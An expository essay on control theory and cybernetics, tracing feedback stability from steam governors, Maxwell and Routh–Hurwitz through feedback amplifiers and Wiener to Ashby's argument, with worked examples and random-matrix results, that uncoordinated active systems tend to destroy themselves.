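# Why uncoordinated activity destabilises dynamic systems, and what keeps them stable

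## Feedback and stability, from steam governors to 1948

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, argued that a dynamic system that acts vigorously without coordination among its parts will usually destroy itself. A dynamic system is a set of variables whose present values determine how they change next, such as the speed of a steam engine and the opening of its valve, or the temperature of a room and the output of its heater. Ashby belonged to cybernetics, a movement of the 1940s and 1950s whose members used the same mathematics to study control in machines and in animals. They inherited much of that mathematics from engineers, who had spent some eighty years working on steam engines that surged and telephone amplifiers that whistled because of devices added to keep them steady.

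### Equilibrium, feedback and runaway

The state of a system is the set of values of its variables at one moment, and an equilibrium is a state that the system does not leave unless something disturbs it. A cone balanced on its point and a cube resting on one face are both in equilibrium, but a slight touch makes the cone fall over, while the cube drops back if it is tilted a little. Only the cube's equilibrium is stable, which means that after a small disturbance the system returns to that equilibrium or stays within set limits of it. Many thermostats, as Ashby observed, stay within limits without ever coming fully to rest. They settle into a small, regular swing around the set temperature and still work well.

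Cones and cubes have only a fixed stock of energy. The systems that interested Ashby draw on a supply of energy, as an engine draws on its boiler, and they can be very active while in equilibrium. An engine running at a constant speed, for example, is in equilibrium with respect to its speed. The supply also allows a small deviation to grow into a large one.

James Watt's governor of 1788 is the standard example of a device that prevents such growth. Two heavy balls hang from arms on a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the balls drop, the valve opens and the engine speeds up again. The engine's speed therefore influences itself through a closed chain of effects, which engineers call feedback. The governor's feedback is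 negative because it opposes deviations, whereas positive feedback enlarges them. A thermostat also uses negative feedback, turning the heating up when the bath is too cold and down when it is too warm.

Reversing a single part changes negative feedback into positive. Ashby imagined a thermostat set at 37 °C, with a disturbance that has pushed the temperature to 40 °C. If the thermostat works properly, an observer can predict that the temperature will stay between, say, 36 and 40 °C. If one component is installed backwards, the excess warmth turns the heating up, and only something outside the system can limit the temperature. Ashby suggested the melting point of the solder. A deviation that grows each time it passes round a feedback loop is called a runaway.

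### Gain and delay in a single loop

A correction in the right direction can still fail to stabilise a system if it is too large or comes too late. A small calculation shows how much each fault matters.

Take a water bath with a thermometer that gives one reading a minute. Let x(t) be the deviation from the set temperature at minute t, in degrees, and suppose that the apparatus then adds or removes enough heat to shift the temperature back by k times that deviation:

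x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t)

The number k is the gain of the correction, the factor by which it multiplies the deviation. The right-hand side equals (1 − k)·x(t), so the deviation changes by a factor of 1 − k each minute. It dies out when 1 − k is between −1 and 1, which means k is between 0 and 2. With k = 0.5, the bath loses half its deviation each minute. With k = 1.5, it overshoots each time to half the previous distance on the other side, but still settles. With k = 2.5, each correction is in the right direction but overshoots so far that the bath ends up with a larger deviation than before.

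Now let the correction act on the previous reading instead of the current one:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

Both versions in the table start just after a disturbance has warmed the bath by 8 degrees. In the delayed version, the first correction is zero because it is based on a reading taken before the disturbance, when the bath was at the right temperature.

| Gain k | Deviations, correction on the current reading | Deviations, correction on the previous reading |
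|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 8, 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1 |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1, 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 | 8, 8, −4, −16, −10, 14, 29 |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27, 40.5, −60.75, 91.125 | 8, 8, −12, −32, −2, 78, 83 |

The middle row shows that a gain of 1.5 is stable without delay but unstable with it. By the third reading the delayed bath is already 4 degrees too cold, but the next correction is still based on the earlier reading of 8 degrees too warm, so it cools the bath further, to 16 degrees too cold.

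We can find the exact limit by assuming that the deviation is multiplied by a constant factor z each minute. The delayed rule then gives z² − z + k = 0. The two solutions are the characteristic roots of the system (the eigenvalues of its matrix), and every deviation dies out only if both are smaller than 1 in size. When k is above ¼, the roots form a complex pair whose product is k, so each has size √k, which is below 1 only if k is below 1. For positive k up to ¼, both roots are real and lie between 0 and 1. One minute's delay therefore halves the usable range of gains, from 0–2 to 0–1. At k = 1, the bath without delay reaches its set temperature in one step, whereas the delayed bath's deviation cycles through 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0 indefinitely.

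### Maxwell's governors

About 75,000 governors were in use in Britain by 1868, and many of them hunted, meaning that the engine's speed swung up and down instead of settling. The astronomer George Biddell Airy had tried to explain the fault in 1840 but reached an equation he could not solve. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell got further in *On Governors*, a paper the Royal Society received in February 1868. He simplified the problem by asking only whether a small disturbance of the machine's steady running would grow or die away, rather than trying to find the machine's whole motion.

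Maxwell separated two ways of regulating speed. In what he called a moderator, the resistance to the engine rises in proportion to its excess speed. If P is the driving power, R the resistance of the load, M the inertia of the machine and V its normal speed, the actual speed v obeys

M·dv/dt = P − R − F·(v − V)

where F measures the strength of the regulation. Such a machine cannot hunt, because the equation has the single root −F/M, which is always negative. But it settles at v = V + (P − R)/F, so an engine that loses part of its load runs permanently fast. A true governor, in Maxwell's sense, removes this error. The excess speed drives a separate moving piece, which goes on tightening a brake for as long as the speed is above normal, so the machine can come to rest only at V itself. The gain in accuracy has a price, though. When the speed has fallen back to V the moving piece is still travelling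 and the brake is still on, and the engine goes on slowing past the speed it was meant to keep.

The engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor of this type for electrical experiments. Weights on the main shaft rubbed against a loose wheel, friction turned the wheel, and the wheel worked the brake. Write u for the deviation of the shaft's speed, y for the deviation of the wheel's position, B for the wheel's inertia, Y for the viscous drag on it and G for the braking force that each unit of its movement produces. Maxwell's two equations then reduce to

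M·du/dt = −F·u − G·y

B·d²y/dt² = F·u − Y·dy/dt

These equations are linear, meaning that doubling every deviation doubles every effect, but they only approximate the real machine. The pressure of the rubbing weights grows with the square of the speed, and Maxwell replaced that square with a straight-line approximation, reasoning that the speed varies within very narrow limits. If the normal speed is 100 and the engine runs at 101, the square rises by 201, and the straight line gives 200. Ashby stated the general theorem that a system whose equations are smooth behaves like a linear one close to an equilibrium. Linearisation makes nearly all the later tests usable but confines them to small deviations, so a machine that passes them may still fail after a large shock.

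The solutions of a linear system in continuous time change as e^(λt), where λ is one of the system's characteristic roots. If λ is real, the deviation grows or shrinks steadily, depending on the sign of λ. If λ is complex, α ± βi, the deviation oscillates, and the sign of α determines whether the swings widen or narrow. Maxwell listed these four motions as the ones a disturbance can show. A governor is unusable if the disturbance grows in either way, so all the roots must have negative real parts. He remarked that inventors usually attended only to the motion they had designed for and overlooked the oscillating roots.

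For Jenkin's governor the roots come from a cubic equation, and Maxwell found that the motion is stable only if

(F/M + Y/B)·(Y/B) > G/B

If M, B and F are all 1, the condition becomes Y·(1 + Y) > G. With a drag (Y) of 1, any braking strength (G) below 2 is safe, and anything above 2 makes the swings grow. With no drag, no positive braking strength is safe. Maxwell's remedy was therefore to hang the governor's weight in a viscous liquid, which resists its movement.

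Maxwell reported that as Jenkin increased the regulating power of his governor, the correction became faster and faster until the governor broke into "a dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. The equation predicts this kind of behaviour, but Maxwell did not give a measured value of G at which the dancing began, so the agreement is only qualitative.

### A test on the coefficients

Maxwell could determine stability for equations up to the third degree. When he analysed a machine that combined two governors, he reached a fifth-degree equation. He found only two necessary conditions for stability and could not show that they were sufficient. Engineers were already using the machine. He left the general problem to mathematicians. Edward Routh solved it in England in 1877, and Adolf Hurwitz, working in Zürich, found an equivalent solution in 1895. The Routh–Hurwitz test determines from an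 equation's coefficients whether all its roots have negative real parts, without computing the roots.

The test for a cubic λ³ + aλ² + bλ + c = 0 is that a, b and c are all positive and ab is greater than c. The second condition comes from the border between stability and instability, where an oscillation neither grows nor fades and λ is a purely imaginary number ωi. Substituting ωi into the equation and separating the real and imaginary terms gives c = aω² and b = ω², so c = ab. The oscillation fades if c is smaller than ab and grows if it is larger.

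Ashby worked through two cubics that show why the second part is needed. The first comes from three variables that all act on one another:

dx₁/dt = −5x₁ + 4x₂ − 6x₃

dx₂/dt = 7x₁ − 6x₂ + 8x₃

dx₃/dt = −2x₁ + 4x₂ − 4x₃

Its characteristic equation has the coefficients 15, 2 and 8. The system is stable because all three are positive and 15 × 2 = 30 is greater than 8. The roots are −14.902 and −0.049 ± 0.729i. The real part of the complex pair is close to zero, so the system is only just stable. A disturbance oscillates with a period of about 8.6 units of time and loses roughly a third of its amplitude in each cycle.

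Ashby's other example has the coefficients 1, 1 and 21. All are positive again, but 1 × 1 is far less than 21. The roots are −3 and 1 ± 2.45i, and the real part of +1 makes the oscillation about thirteen times larger in every cycle. Checking only the signs of the coefficients would miss this instability.

### Amplifiers that sing

Telephone engineers met the same problem in the 1920s. A long line needs amplifiers, or repeaters, at intervals. Guarnieri (2017) recounts in *Negative Feedback, Amplifiers, Governors, and More* that the vacuum-tube repeaters Harold Black worked on produced too much distortion when the signal passed through several in a row. To reduce the distortion, Black subtracted a fraction of each amplifier's output from its input. According to IEEE Cincinnati's *Scanning the Past*, he had a working amplifier with much lower distortion by December 1927, and field tests with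 about 70 repeaters followed in New Jersey in 1930 and 1931.

Feedback reduces amplification but makes it much steadier. If an amplifier multiplies its input by A, and the designer subtracts a fraction β of the output from the input, the overall amplification becomes A/(1 + Aβ). With A = 10,000 and β = 0.01 this is 99.0, about a hundredth of the amplification without feedback. But if the tubes age and A drops by a tenth, to 9,000, it is still 98.9. If this happened in all 70 repeaters on a line, the signal would keep about 93 per cent of its proper strength with feedback, and less than a thousandth without it. When Aβ is large, performance depends almost entirely on β, which the designer can fix with simple and durable parts. *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934) presents steadier amplification and lower distortion as the main benefits, and sets out a design principle for preventing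 the amplifier from oscillating on its own, which engineers called singing.

Singing occurs because every real circuit returns a signal slightly late, and the effect of that delay depends on the signal's frequency. A wave that returns half a cycle late has peaks where its troughs should be, so subtracting it has the effect of adding it, and the negative feedback becomes positive at that frequency. If the wave also returns at full size or larger, it can sustain itself with no input.

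According to Friedland (1999), in *Introduction to stabilized feed-back amplifiers*, Black asked Harry Nyquist, a colleague at Bell Laboratories, for help, and Nyquist answered with the paper "Regeneration Theory". To apply Nyquist's criterion, published in 1932, an engineer cuts the feedback loop, feeds in a steady wave at one frequency after another, and records how large and how late each comes back. The records form a curve in a plane, where one critical point represents a wave that returns at full size and exactly half a cycle late. A loop whose parts are stable on their own can safely be closed if the curve does not encircle that point. Unlike Routh's method, which needs the system's equations, Nyquist's can work from measurements, so it suited amplifiers with dozens of components.

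In *Cybernetics*, the book that named the field, Norbert Wiener (1948) worked out how much feedback various loops can take without becoming unstable. Some parts of a loop follow their input gradually, as a thick thermometer follows the temperature of a bath. Such a part shrinks any wave that passes through it and delays it by less than a quarter of a cycle. A loop with one or two such parts can therefore take any amount of negative feedback. In a loop with three identical parts, at one frequency each part halves the wave and delays it by a sixth of a cycle, so the wave emerges half a cycle late and at one-eighth of its original size. A gain of 8 restores it to full size, and above that the loop oscillates with growing swings. (Wiener's text gives the limit as 1/8, which is the size of the returning wave; the limit on the gain is its reciprocal.) The Routh–Hurwitz test gives the same limit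 of 8. In suitable units, this loop with gain g has the equation λ³ + 3λ² + 3λ + 1 + g = 0, and it is stable only if 3 × 3 exceeds 1 + g, which requires g to be below 8.

Some loops are connected in a way that makes them unstable at any positive gain. Wiener took an example from the engineer L. A. MacColl, a ship that steers itself by gyrocompass. The ship's deviation from its course opens the valves of the steering engine, so the rudder turns at a speed proportional to the deviation. The rudder's angle then determines how quickly the ship's rate of turning changes. The resulting cubic has no term in λ, so b and ab are both zero, and it fails the test at every positive gain, with or without friction from the water. Lowering the gain only makes the swings grow more slowly. A second feedback can stabilise the ship by making the valves respond to the difference between the course error and the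 rudder's current angle. If the valves open wide enough, the rudder's position follows the error closely and the ship holds its course.

### Living bodies

Physiologists had been describing self-correcting processes in animals without any of this mathematics. Walter B. Cannon, at Harvard, introduced the word homeostasis in the 1920s for the way the body keeps its internal conditions within narrow limits. When the blood is too cool, the body shivers and narrows the vessels in the skin, and when it is too warm, the body sweats. Similar mechanisms regulate sugar, salt and oxygen in the blood. Each is negative feedback in the engineer's sense, because a deviation triggers a reaction that reduces it. Cannon's evidence established that such regulation exists and is widespread, but it did not include the gains and delays needed to work out how close any of these loops is to oscillating.

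Wiener came to the same subject through gunnery. During the Second World War, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The predictor was not a success, but according to Andrew Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between how things are and some other state. A gun crew and a pilot were part of the system Wiener had to predict, so he needed to describe human movement in terms that would fit into the same equations as the machinery.

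Wiener's central example was a person picking up a pencil. Nobody decides which muscles to contract. The movement steadily reduces the distance left to cover, so the nervous system must receive information about that distance from the eyes or from the sense of position in the limbs. Patients who lose that sense, as happens in syphilis of the spinal cord, have too little feedback and cannot pick up the pencil unless they watch what they are doing. Wiener knew from ship steering that too much feedback, combined with delay, makes the rudder overshoot. The correction then overshoots further the other way, and the steering engine "hunts" until it breaks down.

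If voluntary movement works by feedback, a similar failure ought to exist in people. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, a former colleague of Cannon's, whether there was an illness in which a patient who tries to pick something up overshoots and goes into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was. It was called purpose tremor and often occurred with an injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

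Wiener considered this a most significant confirmation. He and Bigelow had inferred the symptom before they knew of the disease, which lends their explanation some support. But their evidence was a resemblance between two patterns of movement. Wiener reported no measurement of the gain or the delay in a patient's arm, and none showing that damage to the cerebellum raises either. The tremor of Parkinson's disease complicates the explanation, because it typically appears at rest and often eases when the patient acts. Wiener assigned it to a different set of loops, the ones that maintain posture. That may well be right, but if a separate loop can be proposed for every tremor, only measurements of the loops can show whether the explanation is correct.

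By 1948, engineers could prove whether a given linear loop was stable, and they had working governors, amplifiers and autopilots that confirmed the theory. They knew that feedback could stabilise a machine or destabilise it, depending on the feedback's gain, its delays and how the parts were connected. Wiener pointed out that strong feedback generally makes a system steadier against slow disturbances but less steady against some fast ones. But each of these machines had a designer who could write down its equations, or at least cut the loop and take measurements, and then change whatever was wrong. Ashby wanted to know how a brain of about ten billion nerve cells could reach a stable arrangement with nobody to adjust it.

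## Ashby's argument that uncoordinated activity destroys a system, 1945 to 1952

Ashby became interested in the stability of brains through studying learning. A kitten meeting a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it or dab at it with a paw. After some experience it settles at a distance where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little. Animals' behaviour usually improves in this way when they learn, and Ashby wanted to know what kind of mechanism could produce the improvement.

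More activity cannot explain how a kitten learns to behave near a fire. The nervous system can produce plenty of activity, since the blood brings it glucose and oxygen, each nerve cell branches so that one impulse becomes many, each as strong as the first, and the impulses control powerful muscles. But after learning, the kitten may move more than before or less, and extra movement near a fire can do harm. Ashby generalised the point in the first chapter of his book, writing that if a dynamic system goes into vigorous action without special precautions, "the activity will usually lead to the destruction of the ...". His example was a car with a full tank and no driver, which will probably wreck itself sooner if it is moving than if it stands still.

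No proof accompanies that sentence. Ashby refers the reader to a section of the mathematical appendix, some two hundred pages later, and the reasoning that connects the two runs roughly as follows:

1. A supply of free energy removes the limit that a fixed stock of energy would set on motion.
2. Parts that act on one another form feedback loops.
3. Whether those loops keep deviations small depends on the whole combination, so no part is right or wrong by itself.
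4. Of all the ways to combine many parts, few are stable.
5. An active system whose parts nobody has matched will therefore probably push some variable past a limit on which its survival depends.

Ashby could prove that stability depends on the whole combination. His only evidence that stable combinations are rare came from samples of small cases, and he argued informally about energy and destruction.

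### Energy and the driverless car

The first step depends on a supply of energy, such as an engine's fuel, but nothing in Ashby's mathematics represents it. The appendix treats energy as irrelevant, as Ashby had done for at least a decade. In his journal for 24 July 1941, he noted that his equations dealt quite adequately with the free energy available to the brain and body "by ignoring it". The equations determine whether a deviation grows, but how far it can grow before something breaks or runs out depends on physical conditions, including the supply of fuel.

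The car also fails in a slightly different way from the systems in the appendix. Suppose it travels at 20 metres a second on a straight road, pointing one degree away from the line of the road. It drifts sideways by about 35 centimetres a second, and with a metre to spare it leaves its lane in about three seconds. At twice the speed it leaves in half the time, so more vigorous activity does make matters worse. But the heading error stays at one degree and the sideways distance grows in proportion to time, because there is no driver to close the loop from the car's position through eyes and hands to the wheels. In a runaway, a loop is present and enlarges the deviation. Ashby's general remark covers both failures, but his examples and samples concern only systems whose parts already act on one another.

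### Parts that are right only in combination

During chewing, the tongue has to push food between the teeth as they part, but the same movement would get it bitten as they meet. Ashby concluded that nobody can judge whether the activity of the nerve cells that control the tongue is correct without knowing what the jaw is doing. He made the same point with an engine-driver who closes the throttle by bending his elbow. If the driver moves to the other side of the cab, the same bend opens the throttle. Although nothing in his arm has changed, a response to a red light that was correct is now dangerous.

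A gas thermostat shows how this works in a loop. As the bath warms, a capsule swells and moves a lever, which turns a tap that controls the flow of gas to the flame. Ashby listed six effects that the designer has to consider, from the capsule's response to warmth round to the flame's effect on the capsule. Each effect can run in either direction, which makes 64 combinations. Exactly half of them oppose a deviation, so, as Ashby observed, components put together at random have only an even chance of doing so. A designer who has settled five of the directions still does not know whether the thermostat will work, because the sixth can reverse the result.

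Most systems have more than one loop. Ashby proposed finding them by holding every variable constant except A and B, changing A, and seeing whether B behaves differently. If it does, an arrow is drawn from A to B. Four variables that all act on one another form 20 loops, five form 84, and ten form more than 1.1 million.

These loops share links, so a designer cannot set them one at a time. If three variables each act on the other two, and every pair forms a negative loop, then each pair has one positive link and one negative link. There are also two longer loops, which run in opposite directions through all three variables and together use each of the six links once. Three of those links are negative, so the product of all six signs is negative, and one of the longer loops must be positive. Three parts that all affect one another therefore cannot have negative feedback in every loop. If they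 are stable, it is because the effects happen to be the right sizes relative to one another.

If the parts of a system are stable by themselves, only a loop between them can make the whole unstable. Gardner (1968), in *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems*, a report written under Ashby's guidance at the University of Illinois, described three variables that each settle when left alone. The third depends only on itself, the second on itself and the third, and the first on all three. However strong the links are, the third dies away, then the second, because nothing disturbs it any longer, and then the first.

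### Wholes that differ from their parts

A separate system usually has parameters, which are quantities that an experimenter sets from outside. Ashby defined joining two systems as replacing a parameter of one with a variable of the other. This leaves the internal workings of both unchanged, so any change in stability must come from the connection.

Take his three systems of one variable each, where p, q and r are parameters:

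dx/dt = −x − 2q − 2r

dy/dt = −2p − y + r

dz/dt = p + q − z

Each is stable alone, because x, y and z each settle at a fixed value while the parameters are constant. When they are joined by putting x in place of p, y in place of q and z in place of r, the characteristic equation of the whole is λ³ + 3λ² − 4 = 0. This factorises into (λ − 1)(λ + 2)², so the roots are +1, −2 and −2, and the positive root makes the whole unstable.

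The instability comes from x and y acting on each other. Suppose x starts at 1, y at −1 and z at 0. Left alone, x would fall back towards zero at a rate of 1, but y pushes it outwards at a rate of 2, so it moves away from zero at a rate of 1. The same happens to y in the other direction. The effects of x and y on z cancel, so z stays at zero. Both deviations therefore grow by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time, and they would do so without z.

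The way the parts are joined can matter as much as the parts. In another of Ashby's examples, x runs away when left alone and y settles:

dx/dt = x + 2p₁ + p₂

dy/dt = −2r − 3y

If x acts on y in place of r, and y acts back on x through p₁, both roots are −1 and the whole is stable. If y acts back through p₂ instead, the roots are +0.414 and −2.414, and the whole is unstable. Both connections oppose the growth of x, and they differ only in strength. When x is held constant, y settles at −2x/3. Through p₁, y then pushes x back at a rate of 4x/3, which is more than the rate x at which x would grow by itself. Through p₂, it pushes x back at a rate of only 2x/3, which is too little to stop the growth.

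Two unstable systems can also make a stable one. Ashby joined the pair

dx/dt = 3x − 3y − 3p

dy/dt = 3x − 9y − 8p

to the single system

dz/dt = 21q + 3r + 3z

With constant parameters, the pair has a root of about +2.2 and the single system has a root of +3, so both are unstable. If z replaces p, x replaces q and y replaces r, the characteristic equation of the combined system is λ³ + 3λ² + 51λ + 72 = 0. All the coefficients are positive and 3 × 51 is greater than 72, so the combined system is stable by the Routh–Hurwitz test. A disturbance makes it oscillate, and each swing is about half the size of the one before.

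An engineer might hope to avoid such surprises by testing the parts in pairs as well. Ashby's last example in the chapter on stability rules that out:

dx/dt = −3x − 2y + 2z

dy/dt = −6x − 5y + 6z

dz/dt = −5x + 2y − 4z

Each variable is stable while the other two are held constant, and each pair is stable while the third is held constant. When all three are free to vary, the equation is λ³ + 12λ² + 33λ − 10 = 0. Because the last term is negative, the equation has a positive root. The root is about 0.275, so deviations double about every two and a half units of time.

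These counterexamples prove that stable parts do not guarantee a stable whole, and that unstable parts do not rule one out. Ashby went further and wrote that knowing that two systems are stable when separate tells us *nothing* about the system they form when joined. This is true if he meant that nothing follows with certainty, but his own random tests contradict it as a claim about probabilities.

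### Controls that make things worse

Ashby began publishing on this subject in 1945 with a note in *Nature*, "Effect of Controls on Stability". Conant (1981) placed the note first in *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, a collection of Ashby's papers, under the heading "The Laws of Mechanism". *Design for a Brain* cites it at the end of the chapter on the mathematics of stability, which includes two results about what controls do.

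Holding a variable constant is about the simplest control there is, and it can make the remaining variables unstable. Ashby's example is

dx/dt = 6x + 5y − 10z

dy/dt = −4x − 3y − z

dz/dt = 4x + 2y − 6z

The whole system is stable, and its characteristic equation is λ³ + 3λ² + 26λ + 60 = 0. If someone holds z fixed, the roots for x and y are +1 and +2, so both variables move further and further from equilibrium. The movements of z, which an observer might have mistaken for a fault, were keeping x and y stable.

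Damping one part more heavily can have the same effect. A smaller system than Ashby's shows how:

dx/dt = −ax + 2y

dy/dt = −2x + y

Here y would move further and further from zero if left alone, but x restrains it. The number a measures how strongly x returns to zero by itself. The whole system is stable only if a is between 1 and 4. Below 1, the two variables swing more and more widely. Above 4, x returns to zero so strongly that it no longer moves far enough to restrain y. Considered by itself, x would seem better with every increase in a.

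Ashby also gave a more encouraging result. If the effects on all the variables but one are already fixed, a designer can choose the effects on the last so that the characteristic roots take any desired values. Ashby left out a necessary condition, which is that the last variable must be able to influence all the others, directly or indirectly. If some variable runs away and nothing acts on it, no choice elsewhere will help. When the condition holds, matching one part to the rest may be enough to coordinate the system. But the designer has to know how all the other parts behave, and nobody inside a brain has that knowledge.

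### What vigour adds

In 1950, Ashby recorded in *Volume 12 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* a more general result about the size of the effects that parts have on one another. Adding the same number, positive or negative, to every one of these effects makes the system unstable once the number is large enough.

Something similar happens if all the effects between parts are multiplied by the same growing factor. The characteristic roots of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which represent the effect of each part on itself. As the factor grows, the diagonal entries become negligible by comparison, and the roots divided by the factor approach those of a matrix whose diagonal is zero. The roots of that matrix add up to zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts. Either at least one real part is positive, and the system is unstable once the interactions are strong enough, or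 every real part is zero. The second case arises easily with two parts, for instance when the first pushes the second up and the second pushes the first down. With three or more parts it requires a special pattern, such as the absence of any loop.

Vigorous interaction is therefore dangerous in a fairly exact sense. A system of three or more interacting parts will generally become unstable if all its interactions strengthen by the same factor while the self-damping of the parts stays the same. If the damping also strengthens by that factor, every root is multiplied by it, and the system behaves the same way, only faster. "Vigorous" in Ashby's sentence therefore has to mean strong compared with whatever restrains each part, though he did not say so.

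### Matrices filled at random

A system may be unstable even when its interactions are weak, and strong interactions may be well matched. Ashby therefore needed to know how often an arrangement would be stable by chance, because his explanation of the brain could not depend on an improbable event. Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) lists a paper by Ashby on the probability of stability in randomly assembled systems as in press in 1946. Ashby returned to the question in 1950 with a paper on randomly assembled nerve networks.

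Ashby asked how likely it is that a linear system of n variables, with an n × n matrix of random numbers, has no root of its characteristic equation with a positive real part. He believed that nobody had solved this even for the simplest distributions, so he took samples. He drew each entry from Fisher and Yates's published table of random numbers, with every whole number from −9 to 9 equally likely, and then applied Hurwitz's test. One of his three-variable matrices had the rows (−1, −3, −8), (−5, 4, −2) and (−4, −4, −9). The coefficient of λ in its characteristic equation is −86, and a single negative coefficient is enough to show instability. Other matrices took longer to test. The time for each test rose roughly as the fifth power of n, so a ten-variable matrix would have taken about four hundred times as long as a three-variable one.

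For two variables no sampling is necessary. Let a and b be the entries in the first row and c and d those in the second. The characteristic equation is

λ² − (a + d)λ + (ad − bc) = 0

and the system is stable if a + d is negative and ad − bc is positive. Exchanging the two columns reverses the sign of ad − bc. Since the exchanged matrix is just as likely as the original, ad − bc is positive half the time. Reversing the signs of all four entries leaves ad − bc as it was but reverses a + d, so in half of those cases a + d is negative. The probability of stability is therefore 1/4.

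Cima, Gasull and Mañosa (2021), in *Stability index of linear random dynamical systems*, used the same kind of symmetry to obtain the same value. They found that both roots have negative real parts with probability 1/4, exactly one does with probability 1/2, and neither does with probability 1/4. The probability that both do is slightly lower with Ashby's whole numbers, because a + d or ad − bc is sometimes exactly zero. Deviations die out in 31,099 of the 130,321 possible matrices, or 23.9 per cent.

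Ashby then made the diagonal entries negative, so that every part was stable by itself. In a two-variable system, a + d is then always negative and ad always positive. Half the time, b and c have opposite signs, so bc is negative and the system is certainly stable. In the other half, the system is stable only if ad is larger than bc, which happens in half of those cases if all the entries have the same range of sizes. The chance of stability is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Making the parts stable triples the chance that the whole is stable, but does not guarantee it.

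He also sampled larger matrices. The results "prove little", he wrote, but they suggest that large systems assembled at random have only a small chance of being stable. He recommended assuming that a large system is unstable until there is evidence that it is stable.

In a related problem, random numbers serve as the coefficients of a single equation, and the probability of stability can sometimes be calculated exactly. A third-order equation is stable if all four coefficients have the same sign, which has a probability of 1/8, and the product of the middle two exceeds the product of the outer two, which happens half the time. The probability of stability is therefore 1/16. Cima and colleagues proved that the probability for an equation of order n is at most 1/2ⁿ, and in simulations with a hundred million samples they estimated it at about 0.009 for order four and 0.0007 for order five. This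 steep decline does not transfer directly to Ashby's problem, because random effects between parts do not produce independent coefficients. In 1968 Gardner used a computer to test a version of Ashby's problem with systems of two to ten variables.

### How much depends on the choice of random numbers

In the two-variable case, the probability of stability depends heavily on the diagonal entries. It is 0 if both are positive, 1/4 if their signs are random, 3/4 if both are negative and of the same range of sizes as the other entries, and 1 if both are more strongly negative than any interaction. The last figure reflects Ashby's more general observation that when the diagonal entries are much larger than the rest, the roots are close to those entries, so the parts determine the stability of the whole. Randomly connected parts will therefore nearly always be stable, however many there are, if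 each damps itself heavily and the interactions on it remain small in total.

A neutral distribution would assume nothing about how the system came about. Cima and colleagues pointed out that no distribution can be uniform over an unlimited range of numbers, so they looked for one that makes every set of proportions among the entries equally likely. They used proportions because multiplying all the entries by the same positive number changes only the speed of the system. If the entries are independent and share a continuous distribution with positive density everywhere, only the normal distribution with a mean of zero has this property. This is a good reason to choose it in a mathematical study, but it isn't evidence that growth, evolution or engineering joins parts together in that way.

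Ashby wrote that his results had no quantitative application to the nervous system, and that he was collecting a few fixed points around which the argument could turn. The results are a reasonably good guide for someone who is about to join many strongly interacting parts without knowing their effects. They are much weaker evidence about systems that already exist, because the ecosystems, markets and animals that people observe are those that have lasted, and these will include more stable arrangements than a table of random numbers would produce.

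### From unstable to destroyed

All these calculations are for linear systems, and brains are not linear. This matters less close to an equilibrium because, as Cima and colleagues explained, a nonlinear system returns to the equilibrium in the same number of independent directions as its linear approximation there, except in borderline cases that have a probability of zero. Further away, the calculations can mislead in either direction. Ashby defined the probability of stability at a given state as the chance that the system has an equilibrium there and that the equilibrium is stable. His matrices have an equilibrium by construction, so the samples overestimate this probability. On the other hand, a nonlinear system may have many equilibria and needs only one that is stable and within reach, so it can still be stable if one of the others is not.

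A system that leaves an unstable equilibrium may also stop before it does any harm. Take

dx/dt = x − x³

Near zero the cubed term is negligible, and the deviation grows as in a linear system with a root of +1. As x approaches 1, the cubed term grows to match the linear term, and the system comes to rest there, or at −1 if it started on the negative side. A system that can survive any value between −2 and 2 has only moved to a new equilibrium, but one that can survive only values between −0.5 and 0.5 is destroyed. The singing amplifiers of the 1920s were like the first system. Singing made them useless for telephone calls, but the sound could not grow beyond what the tubes could deliver.

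Ashby's definition of stability allows for this difference. He called a course of behaviour stable within a region if it never leaves that region, and the observer chooses the region. If its boundaries are the limits within which the essential variables must stay for the system to survive, then leaving the region means destruction by definition. The characteristic roots of a linear approximation show that a small deviation will grow, but not where the growth will stop or whether the system can survive the result. The thermostat with a reversed part will destroy itself unless its gas runs out first. For an arbitrary system of many parts, we can conclude at most that destruction is a real danger.

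A system may neither settle down nor break. In the 1960 edition of *Design for a Brain*, Ashby maintained that every isolated system whose present state determines its next one moves towards equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* objects that some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states without ever coming to rest, and proposes replacing "equilibrium" with "attractor", a broader term for the set of states towards which a system tends. Such wandering is dangerous only if it takes an essential variable past its limits.

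In the preface of the 1952 book, Ashby uses the idea of self-destruction differently. He calls it a truism that the unstable tends to destroy itself, and compares it with the truism that the dead cannot breed. He argues that stable arrangements replace unstable ones in the nervous system, as successful forms replace unsuccessful ones in evolution. In the nervous system, only a pattern of connections disappears, and the nerve cells survive to form another. The driverless car cannot try another arrangement, because the crash that ends its unsuitable behaviour also destroys the car. Instability can help a system find a stable arrangement only if each failure changes the connections before it damages the parts.

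## Finding stability by trial: the homeostat, 1947 to 1960

An electric fuse protects a circuit from excessive current by disconnecting it, but it works only once and cannot make new connections. Ashby proposed using switches that replace one set of connections with another whenever a variable goes outside its limits, and repeat this until some set keeps the variable within them. He called a system of this kind ultrastable. Its designer does not need to know in advance which connections will make it stable.

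Some students of living organisms held that organisms are strictly determinate, so that the present state fixes the next one, and others held that organisms can change spontaneously. Ashby (1947) argued in "Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System" that a determinate machine can appear to reorganise itself if one of its variables jumps between two values, as the conductivity across a switch does. In his book he illustrated this with a weight that bobs on a strand of elastic until the strand stretches too far and snaps, and the weight falls. Someone who watches only the weight will think that the law governing it has changed, but counting the strand's stiffness as a variable gives a single law throughout, in which the stiffness drops to zero at a certain length.

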